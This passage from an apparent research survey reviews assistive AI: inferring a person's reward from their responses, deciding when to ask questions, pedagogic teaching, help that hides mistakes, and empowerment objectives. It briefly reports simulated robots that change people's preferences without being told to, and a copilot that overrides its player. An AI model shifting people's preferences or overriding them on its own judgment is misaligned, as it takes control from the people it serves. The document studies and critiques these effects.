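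Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one environment can be enough to identify a person's reward function, up to harmless changes of scale. They assume that the person responds optimally and that the helper can freely set the probabilities of where each of the person's actions leads. Under these conditions, some environment has an optimal response that only the true reward function, or a rescaled version of it, can explain.

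The proof relies on choices between gambles. Suppose the helper guesses that the value of the second-best of three rooms is 60% of the way from the value of the worst to that of the best. If the guess is right, a lottery with a 60% chance of the best room and a 40% chance of the worst is worth exactly as much as the second-best room. The helper lets the person exchange that room for the lottery in one place, and make the reverse exchange in another. If they decline both exchanges, neither option can be better than the other, so the guess is right.

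The helper already needs a guess about the reward to set the lottery's odds. The result therefore lets the helper check a guess in one episode, but it doesn't provide one.

The check also depends on how the person breaks ties. If the guess is right, they are indifferent to both exchanges and may well accept one of them. The helper would then learn only that one option is at least as good as the other, and could reject a correct guess. The theorem guarantees that one of the person's equally good responses settles the question, but they may choose a different one.

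### Learning by acting on a guess

Few helpers can make every action lead anywhere, and most don't need to know the reward exactly. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that works with whatever influence the helper has:

1. Collect the inequalities from all the responses so far.
2. Pick a reward function that satisfies them, using a linear program with a randomly chosen objective.
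3. Work out the best joint plan as if this guess were true, and commit to the helper's half of it.
4. Observe the person's response and repeat.

The helper acts on its current guess, much as Thompson sampling does, and never calculates which maze it would learn most from. It learns when the person does something the guess can't explain.

The average regret goes to zero if the person responds optimally, chooses at random between equally good responses, and one other condition holds. Whenever a wrong guess about what the person wants leads to a plan that is worse than the best one, at least one of the person's best responses to that plan must be a response that would be a mistake if the guess were true. The person will eventually choose that response, and the helper can then discard the guess.

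This assumption can fail in a simple maze. Suppose the maze has two rooms, worth 1 and 2 points, and the helper can open only one door per episode. If the helper guesses that the first room is better, it opens that door, and the person goes in because one point is better than none. If it guesses that the second room is better, it opens that door instead, and the person goes in. Either way, the person's response fits the helper's guess, so the helper never rules out either guess and keeps opening the wrong door in about half of the episodes. A helper that could open both doors at once would immediately learn which room is better.

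So what the helper can learn depends on how much it can change and how much it leaves for the person to decide. It is limited to passive inference if its actions have no effect on where the person's moves lead, and it learns nothing from the person's behaviour if only its own actions affect the outcome.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the person always chooses optimally, the helper can rule out a reward function after a single choice. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model might have made that choice by accident, so the helper has to work with probabilities. It keeps a distribution over reward functions and over how careful the person is, updates it after each route, and acts on the averages.

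Planning also becomes harder when the person makes mistakes, because the helper's best commitment can then depend on where they start. If the person acts optimally, the helper's half of the best joint plan is also its best commitment.

Suppose a person chooses between two corridors. One leads to a room worth 3, and the other leads to a room worth 1 behind a door that the helper controls. The person's chance of taking each corridor is proportional to the exponential of the reward they expect there. If the helper leaves the door open, the person goes to the better room 88% of the time and earns 2.76 on average. If the helper locks the door, the second corridor becomes less tempting, so the person goes to the better room 95% of the time and the average rises to 2.86. But someone already in the second corridor does better with the door open.

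Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that such cases exist whenever the person picks each option with probability proportional to any strictly increasing function of its value, and also when the person is epsilon-greedy. Standard planning methods rely on finding a policy that is best from every starting point, so they may give the wrong answer here. The paper proposes approximate methods that keep two sets of values, one for what the person expects to gain and one for what the pair will actually gain once slips are included. In simulations, these methods did better than committing to half of the ideal joint plan. The advantage grew as the simulated person became more careless and almost disappeared when the person was nearly optimal.

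The helper also takes a risk when it removes an option by locking the door. It gains 0.1 only if it is right about which room is better. If the better room is behind the locked door, the person can't reach it and can't show the helper its mistake.

### The maze experiments

The test maze is a seven-by-seven grid. At each step the helper can unlock two of the four doors around the cart. The person then tries to move the cart, which works 80% of the time and otherwise sends it to a random neighbouring cell. The maze has three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, and each disappears once the person collects it. The cart can be in any of the 49 cells with any of the eight combinations of rewards remaining, so the maze has 392 possible states. Kleine Büning and colleagues also used randomly generated problems with 200 states and four actions for each player.

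When the simulated person was optimal and the helper could see their full policy, a helper that changed the environment had much lower regret within a few episodes than one that saw only how the person responded to a first, randomly chosen policy. This comparison includes what the helper lost while it was still learning.

In a harder version, the person sometimes made mistakes, and the helper saw only their route, usually about ten steps long. The helper also didn't know how careful the person was. Seeing more routes through the same maze improved its estimates, but seeing routes through new mazes improved them much more.

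These results are averages of only five runs in the first version and ten in the second, all with simulated people. But they agree with the theory, and it is plausible that when observations are hard to get, seeing someone in a new situation is usually better than seeing them again in the same one.

If the person is still learning, a new maze shows the helper what the person currently thinks, but it may also change what the person thinks by leading them to a room they have never seen. The inequalities above would then combine choices the person made with different beliefs, and there might be no reward function that satisfies every inequality.

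### People with different aims

The helper in the maze shares the person's reward, but in other interactions the two parties' goals only partly overlap. A car and a pedestrian at a crossing, for example, both want to avoid a collision but are going to different places. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to such cases. Its learner can see its own reward but has to infer the other party's, so it has more feedback than the helper in the assistive bandit.

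The method has two nested loops. The inner loop estimates the other party's reward from the latest interactions. The outer loop adjusts the learner's behaviour to increase its own reward, taking into account how the adjustment would change the estimate. Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over K rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces this upper bound to a tenth. A small gradient means small adjustments no longer help much, but a very different policy might still be better.

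In a simulation of a robot moving around a person, the method scored −21.1 for the robot, compared with −20.2 for a method that knew both reward functions. A version of Kleine Büning and colleagues' cooperative approach, which assumes that the two share a reward, scored −54.2. In a StarCraft battle where the two did have the same aim, all three methods scored about 19. So assuming a shared aim greatly lowers the score only when the aims differ.

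Mao and colleagues calculate both parties' behaviour from the learned rewards and then score it with the true ones, so a bad model also produces an unrealistic opponent. In a game of deception, two of the weaker methods scored 7.6 and 13.1 for the learner, while the method with full knowledge scored 5.0. These scores are useful for checking how closely a method reproduces the real game, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better play.

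### A person with wrong beliefs

Sometimes the helper knows what the person wants, but the person is wrong about how to get it. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) models a helper that knows the reward and how the world works, and a person who wants the same thing but misjudges the probabilities of different outcomes. The helper again commits to a policy, and the person responds in the way that seems best to them.

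One of their examples is a self-driving car whose passenger overestimates the risk of an accident in the faster lanes and can take over at some loss of reward. Suppose the fast lane is really worth 5 more than the slow lane, and the middle lane 3 more. The passenger thinks the fast lane is worth 4 less than the slow lane, and the middle lane 0.5 less. Taking over puts the car in the slow lane and reduces the reward by 1.

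- If the car assumes that the passenger has the right beliefs, it takes the fast lane. The passenger takes over, and the result is −1.
- If the car knows what the passenger believes, it takes the middle lane. The passenger is slightly uneasy, but not enough to take over, and the result is +3.
- If the passenger drives alone, they choose the slow lane, and the result is 0.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same order in their simulations when the penalty for overruling the helper was small. A helper that wrongly assumed the person's beliefs were correct did worse than a person in full control, because the person kept incurring the penalty for overruling it. Helpers that knew the person's beliefs did considerably better than both. This held in the driving task and in a task about finding food while maintaining a shelter.

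They also prove a limit on how much a helper can lose by assuming that the person's beliefs are correct. The limit is proportional to the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities times $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With the simulations' discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, that factor is 400, while the total reward in the model can't exceed 20. The limit is therefore informative only if the probabilities differ by a couple of percentage points at most, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem.

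In this model, the person's beliefs never change. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) lets the person's behaviour change from one episode to the next, partly in reaction to the helper. This is closer to helping someone who is still learning, but here too the helper knows the reward.

A car that didn't know the reward couldn't tell from the passenger's choices whether they overestimate the risk or dislike speed, but it could ask. If they dislike speed, the middle lane may just be unpleasant.

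### Asking only when the answer matters

Many systems first ask questions to learn a reward function and then act on it. Shah and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), argue for an assistant that uses a single policy for both asking and acting. This assistant can put off a question until the answer would change what it does, and skip the question if that never happens. For example, a robot doesn't need to ask where a person wants a lamp until it has to move it. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* also learns and acts with a single policy, but it learns from what the player builds rather than from questions.

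If the helper is 90% sure that A is the better arrangement and 50 days remain, setting up A without asking carries a 10% chance of losing 50 × 0.2 = 10 comfortable days, an average loss of one. If the person is certain to answer correctly, a question is therefore worth asking when it bothers them less than losing one comfortable day. With only five days left, it must bother them less than losing a tenth of a comfortable day.

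If the person gives the right answer only 80% of the time, asking doesn't help, however many days are left. Even after they answer B, there is still a 69% chance that A is better, so the helper would set up A whatever they said.

Two such questions can be worth asking together if a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. If both answers favour B, the chance that A is better falls to 36%, and the helper should switch. Over 200 days, asking both questions adds about 1.1 comfortable days. A helper that judged each question separately would never ask the first one.

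The reliability of a learner's answers also depends on what they have tried. In the table at the start of this section, the person picks the better arrangement 82% of the time after ten days with each and 90% after twenty. A helper that is already 90% sure would have to give them about twenty days with each before a single answer could change its choice, and it would usually do better not to ask.

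### Questions that people can answer

Some questions are hard even for an experienced person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that robots often choose the question whose answer they are least sure of, without considering whether the person can answer it. It proposes choosing the question with the highest information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function.

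Suppose a robot can ask a person whether they want to sit or stand, or whether their monitor should be at 50 or 51 cm. It thinks both answers to each question are equally likely, so it has one bit of uncertainty about each answer. The person knows immediately whether they want to sit or stand. Knowing their preferences would therefore let the robot predict that answer, which means it learns a full bit about those preferences by asking. But the person can't feel the difference between the two monitor heights and would be guessing, so knowing their preferences would barely help the robot predict the answer, and it would learn almost nothing about them by asking.

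The method also determines when further questions would be redundant or too burdensome. In simulations and a user study, it produced questions that were easier to answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' conversational assistant accounts for similar burdens when it asks questions in ordinary language.

These methods treat a question as a way to find out what the person already thinks, but being asked can also make someone think. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan mentions that one of his original examples was a person who doesn't know whether an action is good until they have thought about it more and become less confused. For that person, a question could do what extra days with A do at the desk, and its value would include any improvement in their later choices from having a clearer idea of what they want.

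## Teaching in both directions

A person who knows what they want can show the helper without waiting to be asked. The helper can also teach the person, by giving them the practice they need to choose well on their own. But the person can only show preferences they already have, and the helper needs some idea of what choosing well means to train them.

### Demonstrations that teach

Doing a task as well as possible is often a poor way to show someone what you want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

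Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone who thinks only about their own turn makes two staples. The robot concludes that they prefer staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The person should make one of each whenever they value a staple at between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the upper limit, the 92 staples that the person and the helper would make together are worth the same as 51 of each.

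The 2016 paper also tests the idea on a grid, with simulated people. In the first half of each game, the person steers a robot around. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of three or ten features, and only the person knows the weights θ. A person who simply maximises reward goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. An instructive person picks the path τ that maximises

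$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path, where φ(τ) is the total of each feature on it. The second term is a penalty for being misleading, which grows as the path's features move further from $\phi_\theta$, the features the robot would expect on average from someone with these weights. The number η sets how much reward the person will give up to be understood. In the paper's illustrated example, the instructive path visits both areas of high reward.

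Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights. The robot had lower regret after instructive demonstrations, and its estimate of the reward was closer to the truth on two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three). On those two measures, the advantage was larger with three features than with ten, probably because ten weights are harder to convey in one path.

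Instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot expected the person to be moderately careful. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path. One that expects perfect behaviour finds that many sets of weights lead to the same path, so the person can't show it which set is right.

The simulated person knew exactly how the robot would interpret the path, which few real people would know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still expect experienced users to start demonstrating this way, and they warn designers not to assume that a demonstration shows the best way to do the task.

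### A shared code

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) study a robot that, unlike the one on the grid, takes into account that the person is teaching it. They call a person pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets the actions as chosen partly to teach it. A literal person ignores what the robot will learn, and a literal robot interprets the person's actions as if the person were literal.

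In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, and the salad also needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot doesn't work out what this means, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it makes soup.

This reasoning is circular, because the best signal depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which signals people choose. Fisac and colleagues look for a rule for the person and a rule for the robot that are consistent with each other. The person is more likely to take actions that lead to a better result for the two of them, given how the robot will respond. The robot uses those same probabilities to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

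When there were four recipes and the person was fairly careful, the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal pair. When the person was very careless, the figures were 29% and 24%, because signals are of little use if they are often wrong. Fisac and colleagues calculated these figures from the model, without human participants.

There can also be more than one code. If a person has a blue button and a red button, pressing blue could mean either "pick up the blue object" or "pick up the red object", as long as both sides expect the same meaning. People tend to settle on the obvious code, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the robot will choose the same one.

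### When nobody is teaching

A pragmatic robot can misunderstand a person who isn't trying to send a message. We can work out the consequences in a block-building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person adds one block to a stack of two, and then a robot adds another. The person wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a wider shape, which needs both at the side. Suppose the robot starts 80% sure that the person wants the L.

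A literal person who wants the L is equally likely to start with the top or the side, while one who wants the wider shape always starts with the side. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wider shape rises from one-fifth to only one-third, so it puts its own block on top and completes an L. If the person puts their block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want an L. So a person who wants the wider shape can't get it, whatever they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that this happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L, even if it assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

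A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the L to start with the top block, because that is the clearer signal. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wider shape. The pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The 60% is low because half of the literal people who want an L start with the side block, and the pragmatic robot misreads them.

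Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four combinations come in this order in any game where the person and the robot share a reward. If U is the expected reward, H the person and R the robot, then

$$U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{prag}}) \ge U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{prag}})$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic person. The second holds because the pedagogic person is trying to teach a literal robot, and so does at least as well with one as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for the literal person. So if the robot has to be wrong about the person, it is safer to read a teacher literally than to look for lessons in ordinary behaviour.

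#### What real teachers do

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others were told that another person would watch their path and then play a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. These participants tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

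As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference wasn't significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pragmatic robot had done better.

One reason is that real teachers are inconsistent. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

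The pragmatic robot did not guess the reward any better when it was given a mixed model that predicted people's actions better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can even make the guesses worse. In that example, one reward function is twice as common as the other, but the robot assumes they are equally common. A model with the wrong action probabilities happens to cancel out this error, so it leads to better guesses than a model with the right ones. The example depends on the robot's prior being wrong, which is likely enough in practice.

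*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot is at least easier to control. In the block task, anyone who learns the code can get either shape, while nobody can get the wider shape from the literal robot. This is a good argument for a robot that the same person uses every day, but the paper has no human subjects, so we don't know how quickly people would learn such a code. For a robot that meets strangers, I expect Milli and Dragan's advice to be safer.

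All these results assume that the person knows what they want. Someone who is still learning may choose arrangement B on the second day just to try it, and a pragmatic robot would take this as a deliberate signal that they prefer B. A person who follows win-stay-lose-shift does reveal every reward, but unintentionally, and only to a helper that knows the rule.

### Advice for people who are still learning

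Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested what happens when the person is learning and the helper can only advise. They recruited 52 people online to play slot machines with six arms, each paying between 0 and 4 points, for 30 pulls. In each round the person named an arm, saw the agent's suggestion, and then pulled whichever arm they liked. Everyone played alone and with four agents, in varying order. These agents used the rewards, unlike the helper in the assistive bandit.

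| Agent | Regret when playing alone | "I trusted the agent" (average rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-confidence rule with a shrinking bonus | 22 | 4.8 |
| Upper-confidence rule | 23 | 4.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | 36 | 4.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy, 90% random | 40 | 2.5 |

People playing alone had an average regret of 23. Only the agent with the shrinking bonus, which explores less as the game nears its end, improved on this. The team also did better than that agent alone.

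An agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its team would do. Working alone, the two upper-confidence agents differed by one point, but their teams differed by six. The epsilon-greedy agent that chose at random 10% of the time scored 13 points lower alone than the ordinary upper-confidence agent, but its team scored two points higher, a difference that wasn't significant. People's ratings followed the agents' solo scores more closely than the teams' results, so a designer who relied on ratings could pick the wrong agent for a team.

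People switched to the agent's suggestion on the spot in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. The advice mostly affected what they chose later. Alone, people took 5.4 pulls on average to reach an arm that the best agent would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions.

The best adviser also seemed to depend on the person. Pandya and colleagues grouped the players by how they explored when alone. Of the 21 who tried everything early and then settled down, 57% got their best score with the shrinking-bonus agent, which plays in a similar way, and their average regret with it was only 16. Of the 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate, 39% did best with the 10% epsilon-greedy agent and 16% with the shrinking-bonus agent. The researchers grouped the players by hand after seeing the data, so this pattern is tentative. The study also measured choices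 while players were still receiving suggestions, so it doesn't show how much they would have retained without them.

### Help that hides mistakes

In the assistive bandit, the same action often helps someone now and helps them learn. If the robot sets up A, the person has a comfortable day and also finds out more about A. The two aims conflict when the person has to practise doing something, because good help can hide their mistakes.

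Suppose a car blends a driver's steering with an expert's, giving the expert a weight of 80%. A bend needs 10 degrees of steering and the driver turns the wheel 30 degrees. The car steers 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 degrees and gets round the bend. The driver's error of 20 degrees has shrunk to 4, and they may well think they steered correctly. Without help they would see the error at once, though they might also hit a barrier.

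Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, look for a compromise. Their method takes people into situations where they have the most to learn, and then helps them less. It scores the learnability of a state s as the difference between the expected task reward with and without help:

$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{alone}]$$

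The idea comes from the psychologist Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a student can do with help but not yet alone. For a driver learning to park, the scores might look like this:

| Starting position | Success alone | Success with help | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Awkward | 30% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Nearly impossible | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |

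The planner samples several paths, scores each by its average learnability and its task reward, and takes the first action of the best one. It also multiplies the level of help by 1 − φ. In the awkward position, the expert's weight would fall from 80% to 40%. The 20-degree steering error would then shrink only to 12 degrees, so the driver would notice the error.

The score measures how much help matters, which can differ from how much the person can learn. If the expert could park from the nearly impossible position every time, that position would get the highest score, even for a complete beginner.

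#### Results with simulated and real students

Srivastava and colleagues first trained simulated students to land a spacecraft in a simple video game. After 300 attempts, students who had practised with the method landed better without help than students in any comparison group, including those who had practised alone. They also crashed far less during training than the students who practised alone.

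Sixty people then took part in two driving-simulator studies, 30 in each, and were divided equally among three kinds of practice. Everyone drove unaided before and after practising.

In the racing study, people practised for two laps. Those who used the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary blended steering. Compared with people who practised alone, they improved more in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's line, but significantly less in lap time. The people who practised alone had more than twice as many collisions during practice.

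In the parking study, the new method's advantage was clearest when people parked from an angle they hadn't practised. They improved more than seven times as much as the group that practised with blended steering. During practice, people using the new method had fewer collisions than those who practised alone, but more than the blended-steering group.

These results are encouraging, but each group had only ten people, and the experiment took about an hour. Ratios like five and seven can also be large because the comparison group barely improved. The learnability scores came from other novices and stayed fixed, so the method didn't adapt to each driver as it did to the simulated students.

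#### If the helper can't see the reward

The method needs a task reward, such as lap time, and an expert to provide help. The robot at the desk has neither. It could use its own estimate of the person's comfort in place of the task reward, but the learnability score would then miss some of the most useful lessons.

In the earlier case, the person had one bad day with A and five good days out of ten with B. If only tomorrow mattered, the person and the helper would both choose B. The difference between them is zero, so the desk counts as something the person has already mastered, even though A still has a 27% chance of being better.

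A better replacement would be the value of another trial, which is the chance that a few more days with A would change the person's choice, multiplied by how much they would gain from that change over the remaining days. The helper can estimate this from the person's record, but only with a model of how the person learns.

### Learning how people learn

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) try to learn such a model from data. They represent what the person currently believes or wants as a set of numbers, $\theta_H$, which changes with experience. They train a neural network on recordings of people practising to learn how $\theta_H$ changes, assuming that each action is roughly the best one given the person's $\theta_H$ at the time. The robot then includes $\theta_H$ in its planning, so it can choose actions for their effect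 on the person's understanding.

In the user study, people used hand gestures to steer a robot arm around four points on a table. The arm had a hidden tendency to drift in one direction. Twelve people were recorded learning without help, and ten others tried the arm both with and without active teaching. With teaching, their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The robot had computed a teaching strategy that exaggerated the drift at first, which made the drift easier to notice.

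In simulations, the robot usually stopped intervening once the person understood the arm. It kept intervening only with a simulated learner who ignored small errors and so never quite finished learning.

Tian and colleagues also simulated a robot that changes what people want. In one case, a person wants to put an object in a tray that is too full, and the robot knows which tray has room. In another, the person likes to move the arm straight towards a cup, although approaching from above works better. The robot changed the person's mind without being told to, because this made the task easier later on, and it put in extra effort early to do so. A robot that didn't account for people's ability to learn ended up following their commands.

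Tian and colleagues assume here that "the robot knows best". That is reasonable for a full tray, but at the desk only the person can feel which arrangement is comfortable. The simulated people also, oddly, adjust their preferences to fit the movements they see the arm make, including the robot's share of those movements, regardless of whether they enjoyed the result. A robot with the wrong idea of what is good for someone could use the same method to shift their preferences toward it.

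### When the help stops

Recent experiments show that AI assistance can improve people's performance while they have it but leave them no better, or worse, afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading task with 168 people. Those who had used an AI solved 76% of the problems after losing access to it, compared with 89% for those who had never had it. The people who had used the AI also skipped more problems.

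*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice but worse in a later test without it, while an AI tutor that gave structured support avoided most of the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed in the meantime.

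How people use help seems to affect how well they do without it later. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used an AI more on logic puzzles when asking it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, so this doesn't show that asking caused the difference. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no reliable gain or loss on average after the help ended. But people who had explained their thinking to the AI in at least 40% of their messages later beat the unassisted group by 1.78 discs per game. This is also a correlation, and people who explain themselves may be better learners anyway.

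In the same study, people who had used the AI rated their success in the unassisted round higher than the comparison group rated theirs, but they did not reliably do better. A helper that can't see the reward would therefore have to be careful about using people's sense of progress as a substitute for it.

Some assistants don't encourage learning even when people ask them to. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours, including whether they guide a student towards an answer without giving it away. On one statistics question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, scoring 10 out of 10, while the older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0. Another language model did the scoring, and the test doesn't measure whether anyone learns.

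These studies all involve tasks with right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about people who are finding out what they like. But a loss of independent judgement would also be a problem for a helper that learns from the person's choices. Suppose the person at the desk gets used to the robot and starts suggesting whatever it set up the day before. They may still feel every ache, but their suggestions no longer depend on how they feel, so the robot can't learn anything from them.

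## Helping without estimating the reward at all

A robot that can't learn anything from the person's suggestions can still make the desk easier to adjust. If a box keeps the desk from going down, the robot can move the box without knowing what height the person likes. Several research groups have turned this idea into a training objective for keeping the person's options open instead of guessing what they want.

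### Empowerment

The usual measure of a person's options is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s' \mid s)$$

Here s is the current state, a is an action or a sequence of actions, s′ is the state afterwards, and the maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) the person could use to choose a. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

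Suppose a person can either stay in a room or try to leave by its only door. If the door is closed, they end up in the room either way, so their empowerment is zero. If it is open, their choice determines which of two outcomes occurs, so their empowerment is one bit. If the door sticks one time in five, their empowerment is 0.62 bits.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "potential" empowerment from "effective" empowerment, which counts only the influence that the person's actual behaviour has. The person in the room with the open door has one bit of potential empowerment, however often they use the door. If they go through it 10% of the time, their effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. If they never go through it, their effective empowerment is zero.

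### A robot that clears the way

In an example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal might open door B by mistake. One that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C, which gives the person three places to be, or 1.58 bits of empowerment. Opening the other two doors wouldn't increase this, because the person can't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

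The robot's training reward is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{person}}$$

where the first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's empowerment.

Empowerment is too slow to calculate in real time, so Du and colleagues also use a faster proxy. The robot simulates random action sequences from the current state and measures how much the final states vary. Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, can also make the final states vary without giving the person more control, so the proxy relies on these disturbances being small and similar everywhere.

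Du and colleagues tested both versions on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person and only the robot could move them. For comparison, another robot inferred the person's goal from the person's moves, using a list of possible goals. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
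|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, true goal not among the two | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, any square could be the goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Cheaper proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference worked better when the robot had a short, correct list of goals. When the list was long or wrong, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then walked up to the block and waited. The robot learned nothing new from this, so both stayed stuck until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. An empowerment-maximising robot would have moved the block to give the person more room. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

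Du and colleagues also tested the proxy with 20 people playing a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included the empowerment bonus, and 17% of the time when it didn't. The copilot with the bonus learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. But its training also rewarded successful landings, so the study shows that adding empowerment to a task reward can help, not that empowerment can replace the reward. When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

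### Measuring influence from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the random simulations with a measure that the helper learns from experience. They use effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's action at time t, and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ also sets how far ahead $s^+$ usually is.

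To estimate this, the helper compares a prediction of the future that uses the person's action with one that doesn't. Suppose the person tries the sticking door half the time and it opens on 80% of tries, so they reach the hall 40% of the time overall. Knowing that they tried the door raises the probability of the hall from 40% to 80%, so when they reach it, the helper records $\log_2(0.8/0.4)$, or one bit. It records 0.74 bits when they stay on purpose and −1.58 bits when the door sticks. Weighted by how often each case happens, these average 0.61 bits, which is the mutual information.

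In a large environment the helper can't tabulate these probabilities, so it trains neural networks to turn situations and future states into lists of numbers. Through contrastive training, the networks learn to match each situation with the future that followed it rather than with futures from other moments. The helper scores this match with and without the person's action, and the difference between the two scores estimates the log ratio above, up to a constant. The helper uses this difference as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

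Myers and colleagues tested the method on the grid with more blocks and in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. In the grid with two blocks, it did about as well as the method from *AvE* but took longer to learn. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than a helper that acted at random. The Overcooked scores were as follows:

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random helper |
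|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the helper learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot. It ignored a different pot that was nearly full, because filling it would have done less to increase the effect of the partner's own action.

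The partner in these tests was a program that imitated human players. The random helper also matched or beat reward inference in two of the three kitchens, so reward inference was a fairly weak baseline here.

### Why influence might lead to reward

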